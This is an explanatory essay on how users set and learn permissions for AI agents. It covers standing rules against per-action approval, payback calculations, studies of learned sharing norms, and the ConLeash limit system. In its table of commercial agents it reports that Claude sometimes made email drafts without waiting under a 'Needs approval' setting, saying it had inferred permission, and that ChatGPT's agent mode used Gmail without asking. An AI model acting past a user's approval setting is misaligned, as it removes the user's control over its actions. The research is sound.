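Within the first day, the rules saved more time than they took to set up, and from then on they would save about 45 seconds a day. Compared with model review, they would take 1.4 days to make up the set-up time. The uncertainty is large, but it doesn't change the conclusion much. Adding the set-up time back to the interval for the first comparison gives a daily saving of between 11 and 78 seconds, so the rules would take about half a day to three days to make up the set-up time. This assumes that people keep the same rules, meet similar actions every day and continue to answer at the same speed.

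The calculation leaves out errors. People with standing rules let through about 1.4 more cases of overreach a day than people who approved every action. If each case wastes more than 32 seconds on average, the rules waste more time than they save. A public post, for example, can't be undone that quickly once people have read it.

The extra spending alone could outweigh the time saved. People who approved everything would have spent an average of $12.32 on insurance and lounge passes. People with standing rules would have spent at least $20.09, or nearly $8 more, to save 45 seconds. The difference is a loss only if they didn't want what they bought, and presumably some of them did want it.

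The manager's scheduling agent might perform 18 actions in just under a month. At that rate, the same four rules would save her less than a minute a month. The time saved hardly matters to her, but the rules are worth setting if they stop one client email that she couldn't take back. An "ask" rule will do that only if she reads the prompt properly.

### How far the results carry over

Nobody in the experiment could lose real money or mail, so people probably approved more than they would have in their own lives. But that affects all three groups, so it doesn't explain why the people with rules approved the most. A single short session also can't show whether people would tighten their rules after a few unwelcome surprises, or how much upkeep the rules would need. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing your own rules.

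Recruitment is a more serious concern. At first, the study's software assigned people to the three designs at random. Yan then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, because it was smaller than the others. These later recruits could have differed from the rest, but the main result holds without them. Among the 94 people from the first round, those with standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything (interval 9.8 to 40.2).

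However, only 16 of those 94 people were in the standing-rules group. If each design was equally likely, a group that small would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. More people may have given up when they had to set rules first, or more may have failed the study's quality checks. In that case, the 16 who remained may have been unusual, for example keener to finish. The study needs to be repeated with larger, equal groups before anyone concludes that standing rules make people less safe. The finding that people mostly choose "ask" is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

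In real use, software would also have to work out which rule applies to which tool. The researcher had matched every action in the experiment to its category by hand. Yan separately built a program in which a language model does this from each tool's name and description. In a test, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending the uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

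### How other systems divide the work

Setting four rules with three options each is about as little work as a user could do. Other systems require more precise rules or none at all. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users control an agent's permissions, and found three common aims.

Twelve systems are designed to save the user effort. Six of them accept rules in ordinary language, and most of the others predict what the user would allow. Eleven systems express their rules in a formal notation, which removes ambiguity, but in some of these users must write the rules in a specialized language, which takes longer. Twelve systems enforce the rules without relying on a model's judgement while the agent works, either through ordinary software or by asking the user. This makes enforcement predictable, but only as good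 as the rule or the user's answer.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, although they list one, FORGE, under each. They think such a system is technically achievable and are surprised that nobody has built one. One promising compromise is for the user to write a rule in English, a model to translate it once into a structured rule, and ordinary software to enforce it. Compaction can't remove the structured rule, because it isn't part of the conversation. The user still has to check the translation, and a mistake in it would affect every later action.

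They also tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, using test accounts and folders.

| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | sometimes created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | access to a folder | old sessions kept their access, and the app had no way to revoke it |
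| ChatGPT, chat mode | access to an account | asked about every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | nothing | used Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
| Codex | approval prompts or model review | model review was off by default, and once on, it covered every tool in the session |

The result for Claude matters most to anyone who relies on an "ask" rule. Michael and Roesner reproduced it at least three times. When they asked Claude why it hadn't waited for approval, it said it had inferred permission from their request. Skipping the prompt saved effort at little risk, because a draft does no harm until someone sends it. But the setting was called "Needs approval", and a user who wanted to see every action had no stricter option than blocking the tool. The companies may have changed these products since.

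Commercial agents did better at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allow this, two of them only between sessions. Two others adjust their rules automatically based on what the user allows or denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the adjustment. If a user approves a $25 lounge pass in a hurry, such a system may treat that as permission to buy the next one.

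## Learning what a user allows from the user's own choices

Every time the manager accepts or declines a meeting, she gives her agent some evidence of what she allows. Software could collect these decisions, infer a pattern and apply it to the next request, so she would never have to write a rule. Such a pattern is a learned norm, whether it comes from one person's decisions or from many people's. In the payback formula, a learned norm would cut the writing time W and the upkeep U to almost nothing. But the expected loss from errors, e, becomes a problem because the agent now has to guess.

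### An assistant that learns by watching

In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that software assistants should learn their work by watching the user. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes, summarizes her argument in terms of competence and trust. If users write the rules for sorting their mail, the assistant is only as competent as their programming, which they also have to trust. If an engineer writes the rules, users may not know the program's limits.

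*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) lists four things a user must do to automate a task with hand-written rules: notice that the task could be automated, take the initiative, express what they know in an abstract language, and change the rules when their habits change. Language models have made the abstract language mostly unnecessary, but the user must still do the other three. Maes and Kozierok thought learning would be useful only where people repeat themselves and differ from one another. Without repetition there is no pattern to find, and if everyone behaved alike, an engineer could write one set of rules for all of them.

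Their meeting scheduler stored a description of each invitation together with what the user did about it. For a new invitation, it found the five most similar ones in its memory and predicted the action that the closest of them favoured. It then worked out how confident to be:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / 5

Here n₁ is the number of those five invitations that were close enough to count and on which the user took the predicted action. The distance to the nearest of these is d₁. Similarly, n₂ and d₂ are the number and nearest distance for the close enough invitations on which the user took a different action.

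Suppose the manager accepted four similar invitations, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and declined one at a distance of 0.6. The program's confidence that she will accept the new one is (1 − 0.05 / 0.6) × 5/5 = 0.92. For a less familiar invitation, the program might find only two acceptances, the nearest at 0.5, and one refusal at 0.6, which gives a confidence of 0.35.

The user sets two thresholds. The program suggests an action above the "tell-me" threshold and acts without asking above the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, it would accept the first invitation without asking and only suggest accepting the second. Users can set the thresholds separately for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

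Maes and Kozierok tested seven of these schedulers on several months' worth of meeting problems. The predictions became mostly correct, and almost all the wrong ones had low confidence. But the users were simulated, and the researchers expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

Later work studied real users of location-sharing tools such as People Finder, which let friends see where a user is. These users weren't good at stating rules that matched their own behaviour, and the rules they wanted changed over time. Cranshaw, Mugan and Sadeh (2011) describe specifying such rules as cumbersome and use machine learning to help.

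### Predicting what people will share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents built on language models. They asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about invented tasks, such as booking a flight. For each piece of data the assistant asked to share with a tool, they could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need.

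To predict the answers, Wu and colleagues combined two methods. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a short description of the person and a list of that person's past decisions. They also used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. If Ana and Ben have both shared their hobbies and withheld their passport numbers, and Ben also withholds his employer's name, the program predicts that Ana will withhold hers. When collaborative filtering produced a prediction with very high confidence, Wu and colleagues added it to the language model's input.

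A combination of a language model and collaborative filtering was tested on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, using most of each person's answers to predict the rest. It got 85.1% right, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone, so it improved on the language model by less than a percentage point.

An 85.1% accuracy leaves 14.9 errors in every 100 decisions, but these errors are of two kinds. A wrong grant shares something the user would have withheld, and a wrong refusal withholds something the user would have shared. People had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test and refused 30.7%. The model granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which makes 30.7 × 0.152 = 4.7 wrong grants per 100 decisions. It refused 14.8% of those they had allowed, which makes 69.3 × 0.148 = 10.3 wrong refusals. The same calculation works for shorter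 histories:

| What the model knew about the person's decisions | Accuracy | Wrong grants per 100 | Wrong refusals per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 9.4 | 23.8 |
| Answers on 1–4 tasks | 77.7% | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| Answers on 4–16 tasks | 85.1% | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| (Allowing everything) | 69.3% | 30.7 | 0 |

With no history, the model was less accurate than a program that allows everything, though it made less than a third as many wrong grants. A user's answers on one to four tasks, each usually involving several pieces of data, raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer wrong refusals, so the model mostly learned what a person was willing to share and learned much less about what the person wanted to keep private.

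Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for the model's most confident predictions. These cover only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer about 74 in every 100. At nine seconds a prompt, as in Yan's experiment, the model would save the user about four minutes per 100 requests and make one or two mistakes. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, while the language model alone reached 89.9% on 18.8%. Other people's decisions seem to help more with judging which predictions to trust than with making them.

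These figures all exclude "ask me next time" answers. On average, people answered "always" to 33.8% of requests and "never" to 10.7%, so more than half of their answers were "ask me next time". People under Yan's standing rules also mostly preferred to decide later. The 85.1% therefore applies only to questions that people were ready to settle permanently, which were probably easier to predict. An agent that also predicted answers to the other questions would be making decisions its user had asked to make personally.

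Accuracy also varied widely between people. The model was more than 90% accurate for about a third of them, but averaged only 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. For one person it was right 49.0% of the time. This person was generally willing to share data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social ones. That policy is sensible and easy to state in a sentence, but the model apparently applied the person's choices in one group of tasks to the other.

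### Why a calendar can tolerate errors that a bank account can't

An agent with a prediction can act on it or ask the user. Let a be the time the user needs to answer a prompt, L the average loss when the agent goes ahead wrongly, and p the probability that the user would say yes. Going ahead without asking saves time if (1 − p) × L is less than a, or

p > 1 − a / L

Wu and colleagues' model granted 64 of every 100 requests, and 4.7 of those 64 grants were wrong, so p averaged about 93%. When a is nine seconds, granting those requests automatically saves time only if a wrong grant wastes less than about two minutes.

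If wrongly sharing a meeting time leads to a minute of explaining, p has to exceed 85%, and the model's 93% is good enough. For bank details, suppose one wrong grant in 20 leads to ten hours of replacing cards and disputing charges. The average loss per wrong grant is then 30 minutes, so p has to exceed 99.5%. At 93%, each automatic grant would save nine seconds but lose more than two minutes on average.

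The model got 92.0% of calendar decisions right and 80.3% of banking ones. Most of its banking errors were refusals, which are the safer kind of error but can make an agent useless. When people were willing to share their payment details, the model refused seven times out of eight, and an agent that withholds those details can't pay for a flight.

A better design would grant what the model expects the user to allow and ask about everything else instead of refusing it. The user would answer 36 prompts per 100 requests and save nearly ten minutes. This would eliminate wrong refusals but not the 4.7 wrong grants, so it would still be better suited to calendars than to bank accounts.

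The formula assumes that people answer prompts correctly. If the user would approve a wrong request, asking takes nine seconds and doesn't prevent the mistake.

### Showing an agent what you want, or telling it

Wu and colleagues didn't compare their model with rules that the same people had written. *Should I State or Should I Show?* makes this comparison, but with lotteries instead of permissions. The 267 participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a sure payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. Next, they wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them, while able to look back at their own choices. They then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. The agent's choices could determine participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write a good prompt.

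| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The three-point difference between showing and telling is statistically significant, but over 13 questions it amounts to 0.4 of a choice per person. For the manager, a difference that size would affect about one meeting request every seven weeks. The effort probably matters more, because she makes her choices about meetings anyway, while writing the prompt is extra work.

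Two choices from the more difficult questions were enough to match the written prompt. Two from easy questions brought the agent only to 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way. An agent may therefore learn more from the manager's answer to a client who is in town only on Friday than from 20 ordinary acceptances. It could begin by asking her about a few such cases. Maes and Kozierok's software already allowed something like this. A user could make up an email with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, and the program would store it as an example.

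Choices worked better than prompts for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. This is partly noise, because each of the 13 questions is worth nearly eight percentage points, so a single lucky prediction could make an agent "better". But participants also thought the difference between the agents was much larger than it was.

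An agent given both kinds of information still has to choose between them about a quarter of the time, when they conflict. In those cases, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user who supplies both should find out which one the agent prioritizes.

People also differ in how well they write instructions. In the marketplace described in *Agentic Interactions*, participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people bargain directly. Who wrote an agent's instructions affected the results as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about either. Imas, Lee and Misra call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency".

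Learning from choices could help people who lack that skill. In the lottery experiment, choices had less of an advantage over prompts among people comfortable with AI. But it would disadvantage people whose decisions are hard to predict, such as the person for whom Wu and colleagues' model did no better than chance.

### When approvals record a habit

In *Intelligent Software*, Maes asked whether agents should "automate the bad habits of their owners" or try to teach them better ones. Approving requests without reading them is one such habit. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a program that always approved them would predict almost every answer correctly but give users no protection. Role mining can similarly turn an old mistake into official company policy.

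Wu and colleagues' participants often shared more than they had to. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. Much of this was harmless, such as sharing a workspace's name. But Wu and colleagues scored predictions against what people had chosen, so a model with a perfect score would have overshared exactly as the participants did.

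The design of the prompts can also affect what a program learns. Yan's three groups faced the same seven cases of overreach. Suppose a program learned from each group separately and allowed whatever most of the people who saw a prompt had approved. From the people asked to approve each action, it would learn to allow the call to the airport and refuse the other six. From the people with standing rules, it would learn to refuse only the public post about travelling and allow the rest, including reading private messages and permanently deleting a file. It would also get no answers about a category from people who had set it to "never", because they saw no prompts for it.

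Software could give more weight to decisions that people seem to have thought about. It could ignore approvals given too quickly for the user to have read the request, and give refusals more weight than approvals, since few people refuse by reflex. It could also look at what happened next, such as whether the user undid the action. Each of these methods leaves fewer examples to learn from, which is acceptable for frequent decisions like meeting requests but not for rare ones.

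### Rare actions

The manager wants her agent never to tell one client about another's meeting. She has never had to refuse such an email, because the agent has never proposed one. If it did, Maes and Kozierok's method would compare the new email with the ones in its memory, and might find five approved replies to the same client. When there is no contrary example, the method sets the first part of the confidence formula to 1, so the confidence would be 1 × 5/5 = 1, the maximum. The program couldn't detect that the email was unlike any she had approved, because its stored features cover things like the sender and the subject line, but not whose meeting the text mentions.

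A language model reads the whole text, so it may well notice the other client's name, but it can't learn from her approvals that the name matters. Her approvals also don't show that the danger is small, because sixty good replies in a row, or three months of her requests, are still compatible with a rate of one bad reply in 20.

Other people's experience helps most with rare errors. The first section described an error that happens once in 10,000 requests, which the manager would wait more than 40 years to see. Among 10,000 users like her, it would happen about 20 times a month. The company behind the agent could then make "ask before mentioning one client to another" the default for everyone, including people who have never had the problem. This works only if somebody notices the errors and reports them.

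Shared defaults are less useful where people disagree. Wu and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed about sharing their hobbies or the music they had listened to, and the model predicted decisions about hobbies perfectly. Participants disagreed most about sharing information such as passwords, driving licence numbers and employment details, and the model predicted decisions about licence numbers correctly only 71.4% of the time. Other people's choices are therefore least reliable for predicting what a user will allow when that user most needs a personal rule. In those cases, asking the user by default would be safer than following the majority.

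### Preferences that change

A learned norm can become outdated like a written one, though it should partly correct itself. Maes and Kozierok's program deletes its oldest example whenever its memory is full. A memory of 240 requests would cover a year of the manager's meetings. If she stops taking meetings on Fridays, some of her old Friday acceptances will stay in the memory for the next 12 months. She may have to decline several invitations before the program stops suggesting Friday meetings, whereas she could change a written rule in a minute. A smaller memory would adapt faster but would contain fewer examples of anything unusual.

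An agent that acts by itself stops getting new evidence of what the user wants. Once it accepts all of the manager's routine invitations, she no longer makes those decisions, so it can't tell if she changes her mind unless she complains. If it treated her silence as approval, the old pattern would look better supported every month. Maes and Kozierok's program partly avoided this by listing everything it did and storing an action as an example only after the user had approved it. But somebody has to read the list, which brings back some of the checking time c.

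An agent's mistakes may also change what people allow. In Wu and colleagues' study, 17.2% of participants never answered "always" when the assistant asked only for data it needed, compared with 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. A norm learned while an agent is behaving well may be too permissive for the same user after the agent makes a few mistakes.

### Reading a learned norm

Anyone can read the rule "keep Fridays clear unless a client asks" and see roughly what the agent will do, but they can't predict this from a memory of 240 meetings. To address this, Maes and Kozierok had the program explain each decision by showing the past cases it had relied on. The manager can then see, in terms she knows, why the agent accepted an invitation, but not what it will do next week.

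Cranshaw and colleagues, working on location sharing, instead restricted their learning method to favour small changes to the existing policy, which are easier for a person to follow. A user who understood last month's policy only has to understand what has changed. However, the program may adapt slowly when the user's life changes suddenly.

The lottery experiment suggests that a model could also summarize the choices in text. Claude's summaries of people's choices predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the prompts people wrote, but reading one should take only a minute or two. The manager could have her agent draft such a summary of her past decisions, delete the line about her liking early meetings, and keep the rest. Correcting a page of rules instead of writing one would make W much smaller. The quality of the summary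 depends on the model, though, and GPT-5.4's summaries did no better than the prompts people had written themselves.

The user needs a way to withdraw the norm, whatever form it takes, but few of the research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed provide one.

### Turning one approval into a limited rule

Software can ask the user how widely a single decision should apply, instead of inferring a pattern from many decisions. Ripple-down rules set the scope of a correction by having the expert pick the feature that makes the new case different. Permission systems can similarly ask the user how widely an approval should apply.

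Yan describes Janus, which includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. A test with simulated users showed the risk that a rule which suits one case may not fit a later one. "Always allow" buttons have a more extreme form of this problem, because they turn approval of one email into approval of every email.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that sits between the agent and its tools. It describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. When the agent wants to do something new, the user chooses among several limits, such as searching only the current file or searching the whole folder, and the choice becomes a rule. A later action runs without a prompt if it stays within an approved limit in all four respects; otherwise, the user is prompted again.

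Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language. The software translates these into formal rules that no approval can override. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent is answering a customer's question about a product. The user has allowed it to search the folder `/project/sales/` but has forbidden it to send files from outside `/project/` to people outside the company.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
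|---|---|
| Search the sales folder again | It runs without a prompt |
| Search the user's home folder | The user gets a new prompt |
| Compress a sensitive file from the home folder and email it to an outsider | ConLeash blocks it, whatever the user has approved |

The last action fails because the software keeps track of where data came from, even after the agent has compressed it.

Li and colleagues object that systems like Wu and colleagues' can't guarantee that a safety limit will hold, because they rely on prediction. This objection is sound for limits that must never fail, such as the manager's rule about clients, but has less force for routine requests, where an occasional wrong guess wastes a minute. The two methods could also be combined. A model could put the limit the user probably wants at the top of the list, the user would choose, and ordinary software would enforce the choice.

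On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had allowed. In 50 sessions with real agents, it caught 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a limit. It missed 13, or about one for every four sessions, which is a lot if the action can't be undone. Li and colleagues also had 16 people use both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. The participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit it, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash.

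Those 16 people presumably gave more lasting permissions because limited ones felt safer. Their choices don't show whether the limits were right, and someone who picks "the whole folder" in a hurry has carelessly given a lasting approval. The safest habit is to pick the narrowest option that covers the task, because an option that is too broad may never trigger another prompt, while one that is too narrow adds a single prompt that takes about nine seconds.
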